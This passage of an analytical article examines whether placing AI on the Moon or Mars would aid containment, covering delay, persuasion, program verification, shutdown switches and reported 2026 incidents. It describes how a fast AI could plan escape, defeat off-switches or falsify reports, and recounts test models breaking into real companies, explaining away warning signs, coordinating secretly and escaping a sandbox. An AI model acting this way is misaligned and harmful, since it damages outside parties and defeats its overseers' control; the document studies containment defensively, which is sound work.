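Multiplying an AI's speed ratio by the length of a wait gives the amount of human thinking that it could fit into that time.

| Wait | Ratio 10 (calculated) | Ratio 1,000 (calculated) | Ratio 1,000,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip to the Moon, 2.6 s | 26 s | 43 min | 30 days |
| Round trip to Mars at its nearest, 6.1 min | 1 h | 4 days | 12 years |
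| A person reads and thinks for 30 min | 5 h | 21 days | 57 years |
| Round trip to Mars at its farthest, 44.6 min | 7.4 h | 31 days | 85 years |
| A person sleeps for 8 h | 3.3 days | 11 months | 913 years |
| A message held for 24 h | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

A real system's speed advantage over people varies by task. It might write 1,000 times faster than a person but be no faster when it has to wait for a chemical reaction. Still, the table shows that the delay can either hinder or help an AI. Each time the AI needs a fact from Earth, it loses 4 to 31 days of thinking time, but if it already has the facts, it can use that time to plan.

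Any AI that thinks much faster than people has extra time to plan, wherever it is, and putting it on Mars adds to that time. If an AI in a basement on Earth thinks 1,000 times as fast as its supervisor, it has the equivalent of three weeks to think while the supervisor spends half an hour reviewing its last answer, and most of a year while the supervisor sleeps.

Operators could remove the surplus by stopping the computers after each message and restarting them when the reply arrives, or they could ration computing power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers might justify claiming that a system is safe, notes that an AI could produce superhuman work without having enough spare computing power to plan a superhuman escape. Leong has since argued for reversing the speed ratio by using a weaker but much faster AI as the supervisor, giving the supervisor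 plenty of time to watch for anything odd. These approaches depend on control of the hardware and would work without distance.

Jacob Cannell argued on the forum LessWrong that thinking very fast would discourage an AI from dealing with faraway places. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, light would seem to travel at about 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner. Live conversation would be possible only within a building, and reaching a distant website would seem to take a day or two, so it would make sense to keep a copy of the internet nearby. At a billion times human speed, a message across the internet would seem to take years. Cannell concluded that fast civilisations would break up into many isolated cultures and turn inward, because the faster a mind runs, the more thinking time it loses on a journey through space. If this is right, a fast AI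 on Mars might lose interest in Earth.

Several readers replied that the argument depends on machines getting bored the way humans do. If an AI's goal requires something on Earth, it can wait as long as necessary and switch itself off in the meantime. One reader suggested that patience depends less on how fast a system thinks than on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can usefully plan. Others pointed out that if there are many such systems, a single patient one is enough to make the prediction wrong. For containment, at least, the replies are more convincing, because containment is supposed to work even when nobody knows what the AI wants, and impatience would stop only an AI with certain goals.

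Delay becomes a firm limit when the AI can run only for a fixed time. Suppose a laboratory runs each system for one week and then erases it. If people answer at once, they can complete about 400 message round trips with a system on Mars at its average distance, 12 to 21 with one on Pluto, and three with one on Earth whose computer holds every message for 24 hours (calculated). The system on Earth cannot complete a fourth exchange, however fast it runs. This assumes that nothing it sent out during the week lets it continue somewhere else.

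### Persuasion

Delay takes some of the pressure off the gatekeeper. The AI can't press harder the moment a gatekeeper hesitates, and the gatekeeper can consult a colleague before the next message comes. That might make a difference in a close contest. Gatekeepers did win some of the AI-box games, as *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out, though not reliably enough to depend on. The games were live conversations, so they don't show how much delay would have helped.

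The best-known argument that delay would not help enough comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined at home, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

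At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner are a little over five minutes for the masters, about long enough for them to read two pages and answer. The prisoner therefore wins through preparation, not quick talking. Moving the house to Mars would add 12 to 85 years of preparation between one letter and the next. It would also reduce the number of letters, which matters because Vinge adds in passing that such a mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time." If the masters took 30 minutes over each answer, three weeks would allow about 1,000 exchanges with the Moon, 550 with Mars at its average distance, and ten with a computer on Earth that held each message for a day (calculated). If Vinge was right about this, a long enough imposed delay might outlast the prisoner. However, he doesn't explain why the mind would burn out, and operators can restart a program from a saved copy.

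Vinge calls a mind that is only faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and doubts that it is the important case. Running a dog's mind at very high speed might never produce a human insight, and a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours roughly as ours differs from a dog's. Delay can at least partly offset an advantage in speed, but it would do less against a mind that is also better at persuasion, because that mind would need fewer messages.

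*That Alien Message*, a short story that Yudkowsky published in May 2008, takes the same situation to an extreme and tells it from the side of the prisoners, who are humanity in a world where the average IQ is 140 by present standards. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After six weeks and about half a megabyte of data, the flickering stops for ten years. Scientists spend those years working out that the bits form a picture from a universe with different physics, and they have their theories ready when the next picture arrives. The senders turn out to be not very bright, and are slowly trying to teach humanity the word for "rock." People hide how much they have understood, wait a million years to learn how to reply, and eventually gain power over the senders' world without the senders suspecting anything. All of this takes half a billion years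 on Earth but only three days for the senders.

Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion, at which a signal's round trip to Mars at its average distance would equal nearly three million years of thought (calculated). The people in the story could have coped with that delay, since they already wait about that long. But Yudkowsky mainly argues that people greatly underestimate how much an intelligent observer could learn from a small amount of data, so a link with a low data rate gives less protection than it seems to.

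Both arguments are limited as evidence about real AI because their authors decide what happens. Yudkowsky keeps humanity patient and united for half a billion years by putting most people into frozen sleep and having every attempt to build an AI fail. Learning a world's physics from pictures wouldn't reveal how to persuade its inhabitants, because the same physics allows many kinds of psychology. The humans have to study the senders' behaviour for a very long time. A language model has a much easier start because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

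Restricting what the AI can say limits its communication more than delay does. Babcock and colleagues list yes-or-no answers as heavy containment. A laboratory on Mars at its average distance that got 26 such answers a day would receive 9,490 bits in a year, about as much as 200 words of ordinary text (calculated). A laboratory on Earth would receive the equivalent of about 370 words, so in both places the limit comes almost entirely from the yes-or-no rule.

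### Harmful designs and programs

A drug, machine or piece of software designed by an AI can do harm long after the AI's last message. Once people on Earth have built or installed it, the distance to Mars no longer matters. Delay can help only before then, and only if someone uses the time to find the fault, as nobody did with the toothpaste in Lem's story.

A fixed delay postpones the AI's output but doesn't give inspectors more time to read each page. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a company the size of Google, staffed entirely by highly talented people running a hundred times faster than ordinary people, might produce tens of thousands of pages of technical work a day. If a specialist can check 100 pages a day, checking 20,000 pages a day takes 200 specialists, even if every page is held for a week, because 20,000 more still arrive each day once the first week has passed. To give each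 page more attention, the laboratory has to hire more readers or make the AI produce less.

Even with unlimited time, inspectors could not be certain of judging every program correctly. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves this from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If somebody had a perfect detector of harmful programs, they could take any program and write a second one that runs the first in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The second program would be harmful only if the first one finishes, so checking the second with the detector would answer Turing's question about the first. Since no procedure can always answer that question, a perfect detector cannot exist.

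The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues concerns prediction, although the paper's title suggests a result about escape. They assume that the box works perfectly and ask whether experts who had tested the AI inside it could be sure that releasing it was safe. They also define containment unusually strictly, as a control strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act at all other times. A computer that can send nothing out does not meet this definition, because its harmless actions are blocked too, though most people would call it contained. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input. They conclude that, in practice, checkers would at best have an error rate that is very small but never zero.

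A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) explained in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that inspectors need only a method that works for the program in front of them, not one that works for all possible programs. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is easy to predict. Likewise, no method can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, so engineers rarely encounter one. That is less reassuring about software written by a hostile AI, which might make the effort.

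Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, reports simulations that fit this worry. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, the problem was not typical. It came from adversarial programs, such as ones that consult the checker about themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Pérez-Acle also proves that when the rule is a simple prohibition such as "never open the safe," a checker can catch any violation by watching the program for long enough, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program. For example, one program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an unsolved problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

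A time limit makes it possible to check a program's behavior, but checking can still take a long time. A checker can always determine whether a program obeys a rule that covers only its first million steps, but on some programs this must take nearly a million steps. On equally fast machines, a day of inspection might establish what a program will do in its first day of running, while people may want to use it for years. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) remark that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety and come to no great harm, but they doubt whether the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

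Inspectors can do better by choosing what they accept. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needn't classify every program if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished one. Testing every possible input is possible in principle, because real computers are finite, but it is impractical because an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values (calculated), more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, a filter that checks each output as the system runs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy. Defining "unacceptable" is hard, and building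 a filter that could recognise a subtly harmful drug would require solving most of the original problem first.

The definition can be exact for actions, as opposed to ideas. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove safety properties of the software that stands between an AI and the outside world. Their computer-checked proof shows that the software will enforce its policy whatever the AI requests, so the guarantee does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable. It can cover sending data over a network, deleting files or making payments, but not whether a statement is true or an answer deceptive.

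The proof also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified software. Physical isolation could help, because a lunar laboratory might have only one transmitter, while in an office the assumption has to cover every cable, radio and visitor. The proof would still not cover faults in the operating system or the hardware. The software would also let a harmful design through if the policy allowed the AI to send it.

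### Physical departure

Communication delay hardly affects an AI that tries to leave in a spacecraft. People on Earth would see a launch from Mars up to 22 minutes late, but the journey takes roughly seven months with current rockets. From the Moon it takes about three days. This is the one case in which distance itself gives people plenty of time between a warning and the harm, if somebody is watching and can respond to an approaching spacecraft.

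As in the lunar proposal, the AI cannot leave because it has no rocket and no means of building one, so it is contained by physical isolation rather than delay. A crewed laboratory would contain it less securely, since each returning ship could carry a copy of the software. The journey itself would deter only an impatient system. At 1,000 times human speed, seven months equal nearly 600 years of thought (calculated), which would deter the kind of AI that Cannell describes but not one that could turn itself off until it landed.

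### Safety and usefulness

An AI that can send nothing out cannot persuade anyone or supply a dangerous design, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay to run it. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a perfectly leakproof box would be pointless for that reason, and Alfonseca and colleagues observe that the most secure method might defeat the purpose of building the AI. Vinge applied the same reasoning to rules built into the machine's mind, arguing that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able.

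Clymer and colleagues rate isolation in almost the same terms. In their framework, a developer who relies on isolation must show that the AI can influence the world only through a few intended channels and could not cause a catastrophe through them. They rate this kind of argument strong in practicality, because an AI company could implement it within about a year without new scientific advances. They also rate it strong in the confidence it could give, because at its best it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level without other arguments.

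They rate it weak in scalability, meaning how capable and useful a system it can cover. To reach "moderate," an argument has to apply to AI that could do at least half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Isolated systems could not do that much, because most such work requires contact with the world. One heading in the paper's appendix gives the rating as "moderate," but the explanation under it fits the lower rating. The high mark for practicality applies to an air-gapped computer that a few trusted developers can use, not to a laboratory on Mars, which nobody could build within a year.

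One reply is that a laboratory does not need to do half of the economy's work. It could produce knowledge about the AI, such as whether it deceives its testers, and a few pages a day might be enough. People could also ask the AI for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as formal mathematical proofs. A computer can verify each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Turchin accepts that boxing is a poor solution on its own but argues for it as an additional measure that could stop some treacherous systems. That position is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that the box would hold any AI put inside it.

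*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that boxing and similar measures must each give up one of three things: the generality of the system, a limit on how long checking takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. On this account, a laboratory that accepted a small risk would give up exactness and could in principle keep the other two.

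Delay reduces an AI's usefulness more for some tasks than for others. It would rule out using an AI to drive cars, trade shares or talk to customers. Holding the design of a new drug for a month would matter very little, because clinical trials take years. But delay by itself also prevents the least harm in this kind of work.

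## Can people supervise and shut down a laboratory far away?

Communication delay slows the supervisors as much as it slows the AI. If a system on Mars begins to misbehave, people on Earth see it 3 to 22 minutes later, and their order to stop takes just as long to get back. The least time from the event to the shutdown is

S = 2t + h

where t is the communication delay and h is the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do.

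| Site | Shutdown time if people decide at once (calculated) | If they take 5 min (calculated) | If they take 30 min (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 s | 5 min | 30 min |
| Mars, nearest | 6 min | 11 min | 36 min |
| Mars, average | 25 min | 30 min | 55 min |
| Mars, farthest | 45 min | 50 min | 75 min |

If the laboratory is on the Moon, nearly all of the delay comes from human hesitation, as it would on Earth. If it is on Mars, at the planet's average distance, even supervisors who never hesitate lose 25 minutes to the signal's round trip, which is 17 days of thought for a system with a speed ratio of 1,000 (calculated). Spacecraft operators already work with longer delays. A command takes almost 23 hours to reach the Voyager 1 probe, according to NASA, and the reply takes just as long.

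People can cut off the AI's messages faster than they can stop the laboratory, because they can switch off the receiver on Earth without waiting for a signal to reach Mars. Cutting off messages works only if nobody else points a large enough antenna at Mars. The shutdown command matters because of what the AI might do on the site, such as tampering with its off switch or taking over a robot.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an off switch is useful only if people identify the danger in time, the dangerous activity is in components they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. A remote site makes the second condition easier to meet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI runs only in data centers, but possibly infeasible once it has spread across personal computers,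 and Mars has no personal computers for it to spread to. However, distance makes it much harder to identify the danger in time.

### Automatic triggers

The usual remedy is to let equipment on site make the decision. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, gives the example of the Saturn probe Cassini. If one of its valves had failed to close, the pressure in its tanks might have reached a catastrophic level before the first reading arrived on Earth, because signals took well over an hour. Engineers therefore program a craft to handle faults this urgent itself and leave the rest to people on the ground. When a sensor reading stays beyond its limit for long enough, the craft runs a prepared response, which often ends in a "safe mode" where it turns off everything inessential and waits for instructions.

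An AI laboratory would need automatic triggers wherever it was. Turchin suggests that a treacherous turn might be visible for only a millisecond, in which case even a supervisor in the next room would miss it. On Earth, though, a person can step in within seconds if the trigger fails.

Spacecraft show that automatic protection can handle breakdowns at a great distance, but they are much weaker evidence that it can handle sabotage. Morgan writes that engineers do not usually require fault protection to guard against sabotage or design errors, and that they assume faults happen one at a time. A hostile AI could cause several faults at once, or act in ways the sensors don't measure.

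*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, it recommends automatic circuit breakers modelled on stock-trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, it recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps that people authorise, because an intelligent adversary adapts to the defence. Distance slows this second kind of response most, since people have to see the result of one step before choosing the next. Four steps, with half an hour's thought before each, would take two hours for a laboratory on the Moon and 3 hours 40 minutes for one on Mars at its average distance (calculated).

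### Dead-man's switches

An AI that controls the antenna can block an order to stop. It gains nothing by blocking the signals to a dead-man's switch, which shuts the system down when permission stops arriving. Turchin's hourly confirmation would work over the distance between Earth and Mars, because people can send each permission without waiting for a reply to the last.

A switch that stops the system when permission runs out would be slower than a direct order. If each permission lasts for a time P and people withhold the next one when they see trouble, the system may keep running for up to 2t + h + P after the event, where t is the one-way signal delay and h is the time people take to decide. With hourly permissions and half an hour to decide, that is up to 90 minutes on the Moon and 1 hour 55 minutes on Mars at its average distance (calculated). It would be sensible for supervisors to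 send the order as well and keep the switch as a backup.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the switch into the chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each of which would block an essential operation unless it had a recent licence. To get a licence, the circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a licence and reuse it later. To bypass the switch, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the working parts beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about half a percent of a current AI chip.

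Petrie designed this mainly to stop people from using stolen or diverted chips, but it could also help people supervise a distant laboratory. Each licence runs out after a set number of operations, however long they take, so supervisors could limit how much a fast system computes while a message is on its way. But each licence requires a full round trip, so one for Mars would have to last at least 45 minutes when the planet is farthest away, and longer to allow for lost signals. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days so that a broken connection doesn't halt the chips, but the chips could then keep running for days after supervisors stopped renewing the licences.

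The switch also works only if people are willing to let it trip. If they automate the renewals, it will detect little besides a broken link. If they renew by hand after reading reports that the AI can falsify, they will probably keep renewing.

Spacecraft built by JPL have a similar timer but respond differently to silence. Each command from Earth resets a countdown, usually of several days, and if it reaches zero, the craft is programmed to act as if it can no longer receive commands. Cassini's program would then put the craft into safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. If none came, it would swap radio parts and antennas, with pauses of five to seven hours, and repeat the sequence until a command got through. In an AI laboratory, silence should stop the AI, but a simple separate computer should keep the equipment warm and keep trying to reach Earth.

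### Physical disconnection and destruction

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a facility's fail-safes, with six levels of isolation. It is written for an ordinary data center on Earth, and it acknowledges that any discussion of such systems is speculative. The last column below adds what recovery would involve at a site with no people.

| Level | What happens | Recovery at an unstaffed site (inferred) |
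|---|---|---|
| Standard | The AI runs and communicates under the usual restrictions | None needed |
| Probation | Administrators restrict its inputs or outputs, or keep fuller records | A command from Earth |
| Severed | It loses every channel, but the machines stay on for examination | A command from Earth |
| Offline | All the machines lose power, and their cables disconnect reversibly | A command to a motor that reconnects the cables |
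| Decapitation | The fail-safe damages the cables | A robot or a visiting crew fits new ones |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or other means destroy the equipment | A new laboratory |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five. An AI would therefore have to win over five of them to get its restrictions relaxed. It would also need five to prevent tightening, because any three it hadn't won over could still tighten the restrictions. The administrators' console and the machines also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats, and if either side misses one, the system goes offline.

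The design connects the console to the machines with dedicated wiring, which is simple inside one building. A heartbeat between Earth and Mars would fail whenever clouds covered a laser station, so a remote laboratory would have to keep the fast heartbeat on the site and rely on slower permissions from Earth. The voting rule adapts better because equipment on Mars could tighten the isolation by itself. Only a vote on Earth could relax it, and a 25-minute wait for that permission would do no harm.

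Distance also makes it easier to accept destroying the laboratory. Turchin's list of ways to turn off an AI includes a bomb, perhaps even a nuclear one. Nobody could responsibly use such a bomb near a city, but an unstaffed laboratory on the Moon would have no people nearby. Its owners might still hesitate to destroy it because it would take years to replace, especially if they suspected a false alarm.

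Maintenance is a bigger problem. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to visit in person, as they do under nuclear weapons treaties. The inspectors would check that the destructive devices still work, that nobody has opened the tamper-resistant cases, and that the AI has not persuaded a technician to add hardware. Such visits are practical on the Moon. Efficient flights to Mars leave only about every 26 months and take seven months, so the owners might have to wait up to 33 months for an unplanned inspection (calculated).

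### When the Sun blocks the link

During solar conjunction, which happens about every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. Hot, ionized gas around the Sun can corrupt radio signals, and JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun* explains that NASA stops transmitting for several days before and after conjunction so that no spacecraft receives a garbled command. In 2023 the pause lasted two weeks. JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023) reports that engineers expected to receive health updates on all but two of those days, so they could monitor the spacecraft for most of the pause but could not send commands. For the next conjunction, NASA announced that it would have no contact with any Mars mission from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026.

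Any dead-man's switch with a period of hours or a few days would trip during such a gap. The operators could issue a permission that lasts 18 days, but this would give a system with a speed ratio of 1,000 the equivalent of 49 years without supervision (calculated). The system could also work out years in advance when the gap would come. The operators could instead switch the AI off before each conjunction and restart it afterwards. That would take up 18 days in every 26 months, or about 2% of the working time (calculated), which seems a small loss. The rovers do something similar, staying parked and making observations from lists that their teams have prepared.

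Relay satellites could remove the gap in contact when the Sun blocks the signal, at some expense. *A Systematic Review of Lagrange Points Applications in the Solar System* (2025) describes a proposal to place several around the inner solar system to route signals around the Sun. *Two-Leg Deep Space Relay Architectures* (2022) considers switching between a relay at L4 or L5 and a direct radio link as conjunction approaches, depending on which has the clearer path. Going through L4 would lengthen the communication delay from about 21 minutes to 27 (calculated for Mars at its average distance from the Sun). A laboratory on the near side of the Moon would not need these relays, because the Earth is always in view.

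Conjunction can also interrupt a rescue. NASA's orbiter MAVEN got into trouble in December 2025 while it was behind Mars and out of contact. Fragments of tracking data suggested that it was rotating unexpectedly and might have changed its orbit. Engineers sent recovery commands and had the Curiosity rover photograph the part of the sky where MAVEN should have been, but it wasn't there. Solar conjunction then interrupted the effort for 18 days. Scientific American's *NASA’s Mars mission MAVEN is lost forever* (2026) reports that NASA gave up on the craft in June 2026, before the investigation into the cause was finished.

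The conjunction did not cause the loss, and officials already thought recovery unlikely before the conjunction ended. But six months later, people on Earth still did not know for certain why a machine they had designed had stopped responding. If a laboratory on Mars stopped responding, they would have the same difficulty telling whether its dead-man's switch had worked or its AI had cut the link.

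### People or robots on the site

Resident staff would solve much of this. They could disconnect a cable in seconds, replace a damaged one and inspect the off switch every morning, even during conjunction. But they would interact with the AI without delay, like researchers inside a sealed site on Earth, so the distance would not protect them from persuasion. They might be more exposed than people on Earth, because a worried technician on Mars would wait at least six minutes for a colleague on Earth to reply, while the AI would answer immediately.

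Turchin's precautions for operators include supervision by someone outside the room, protection of their personal details, and a ban on carrying data storage in or out. He compares the supervision to aviation, where pilots typically make several mistakes an hour but a second pilot and ground controllers catch them. If the laboratory were on Mars, a supervisor on Earth would be commenting on a conversation that had already moved on. It might be safer to give the laboratory's staff no channel to the AI. They would look after the hardware and the switches, while researchers on Earth asked the questions. The AI could then reach the staff only by persuading the researchers to give them instructions.

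Staff also make drastic measures harder to use. Nobody would flood or blow up a building with people inside, and if the AI's computers shared a power supply with the crew's air and heating, even switching off the electricity could kill them. Builders could install separate power supplies, but they would have to send more equipment.

An unstaffed site needs machines to do the repairs. NASA (2025) has added a Lunar Utility Rover to its plans for exploring the Moon, with a mechanical arm for maintaining and repairing other equipment. A laboratory would need a similar machine to replace failed computers and clean solar panels, but a machine that can fit a new cable can also undo decapitation. Turchin warns that containment becomes difficult if an AI can create robots, and it would be easier for the AI to use robots already on site than to create them.

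Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. Some of these alone might be enough for it to survive locally. A laboratory that repaired itself and built its own extensions would have small versions of all five on one site. It would still need advanced chips from Earth, which would limit how much computing power it could add, but it could dig, build and generate electricity without supplies from Earth.

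The builders could instead give the laboratory no robots, include some spare machines and accept that it would gradually wear out. If they wanted repairs, people on Earth could control robots through a separate link that the AI's computers could not reach. Remote control would be awkward on the Moon and impossible on Mars, where the robots would have to follow prepared instructions or act autonomously, and a robot able to repair a data center autonomously might also need to be contained.

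### The first-strike argument

Forrest Landry has argued that separated worlds would end up destroying each other. The argument, quoted in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023), is about human settlements. Landry argues that limits on communication would make the cultures and technologies of Earth and Mars drift apart until neither could keep track of the weapons the other might have built. Each would know only that the other could destroy it at any moment, without warning or defence, and one of them would "for sure" strike first.

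Most of the replies disputed that this was certain. A commenter named Larks pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet the Australians showed no desire to attack Britain. People could also travel between the planets to work, study or inspect weapons. Landry answered that the drift would take hundreds or thousands of years, and that the old empires changed slowly and never had the means to destroy one another completely. Others suggested that one world might be advanced enough to watch the other, or that settlements elsewhere in the solar system would deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

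Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* questioned the role of delay. News of a public invention would reach the other planet within 22 minutes, and a spy's report of a secret one would arrive only 22 minutes later than on Earth. One reader added that striking first would give no advantage, because defenders would see an attacking fleet long before it arrived. Another replied that a single ship could release thousands of nuclear weapons among decoys, or capsules of a deadly virus. The first reader answered that the ship would have to be invisible or very fast, and that doing both would be hard because reaching a high speed takes so much energy or time.

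The replies seem right that 22 minutes of delay cannot produce this outcome. Secrecy and the months of travel needed to inspect a site are more plausible causes, and secrecy is already a problem between countries on Earth. The argument applies even less to a small AI laboratory, which starts with no weapons and runs on equipment that people on Earth designed and can turn off.

It applies better to a site with robots, factories and long periods without supervision. Landry's defence also depends more on how much changes than on how many years pass, and a system with a speed ratio of 1,000 would do 300 years of thinking in under four months (calculated). Once people could no longer tell what such a site had built, they would have a reason to destroy it on suspicion. An AI that expected this would have a reason to disable the destructive devices first, or to hide what it was doing. Inspectors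 could find out within days what a site on the Moon had built, if the AI let them in.

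## How well has physical isolation held in practice?

Nobody has kept an AI on another world, so the evidence comes from ordinary data centers and from past attempts to quarantine material from space. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In most of these tests, the developer believed the model had no internet connection, but somebody had left one open by mistake.

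### Sealed tests with an open connection

Most of the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the "flag," from another machine. Developers want to see the model's full ability, so they leave out the safeguards that block hacking in their released products. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that leaving out these safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

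Anthropic found four incidents, all in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and the instructions didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. The table is based on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

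| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took data and deleted records | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Searched about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
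| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the first two affected companies it reached had noticed anything. The first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A wider automated search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

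In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' goals or values. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and appeared to believe it. Anthropic had changed its view by September, after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way during the run. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off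 from the internet as intended.

In May, Google's Gemini model was supposed to retrieve data from a fictional company during an exercise run by Irregular, but the fictional company shared its name with a real business and the internet connection was open. Gemini got into three companies' systems using passwords it guessed or found in public. Irregular told Google in late July, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), and Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. In Google's view, the model acted appropriately, because it did no damage and stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson saying that the same issue had affected other laboratories.

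Google defends the model's behaviour but doesn't address the barrier, which had already failed by the time the model stopped. Stopping three times is also weak evidence that the model would stop reliably. Anthropic's internal research model stopped too, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it kept attacking in most of the repeats.

Meta has disclosed less. In August it confirmed that a configuration error by Irregular had put its Muse Spark model online during a cybersecurity test, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in an outside service. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, the model altered the internal systems of the company it entered. Irregular discovered the breach and told Meta. An Irregular spokesperson said that it was neither a "sandbox escape" nor a sophisticated attack.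 The model didn't have to escape, because the configuration error had already put it online. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of August, Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account.

### The case where the barrier was deliberate

OpenAI's incident is worse news for containment because the models escaped through a connection that its engineers had allowed on purpose. The engineers had isolated the test machines except for access to an internal server, which fetched and stored software packages for the models to install. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to work their way to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and called the incident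 unprecedented.

This breach resembles Babcock and colleagues' imagined Super Mario player, which breaks out of its console because it can get a higher score outside. The real models were also aiming only for a good result. People noticed this breach much sooner than the others. OpenAI's security team spotted unusual activity, and Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack on its own systems when the two companies got in touch.

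Fortune reported that OpenAI researchers later found the models had been using an internal message board to help one another with tasks before the breach, without the company's knowledge. Babcock and colleagues had listed signals between parallel experiments among the things a container must prevent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, announced the day before, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) and posted to the website GitHub.

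Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records a further case, in which the model was not isolated. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### What a distant site would have changed

A laboratory on the Moon or Mars would have no local internet that someone could leave it connected to, but its link to Earth would end at a ground station surrounded by ordinary networks.

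| Cause of failure | At a distant site with a link to Earth (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Test machines connected to the internet by mistake | Prevented on site, but the same mistake is possible at the ground station |
| Fictional target with a real company's name | Reproduced if the link reaches the internet |
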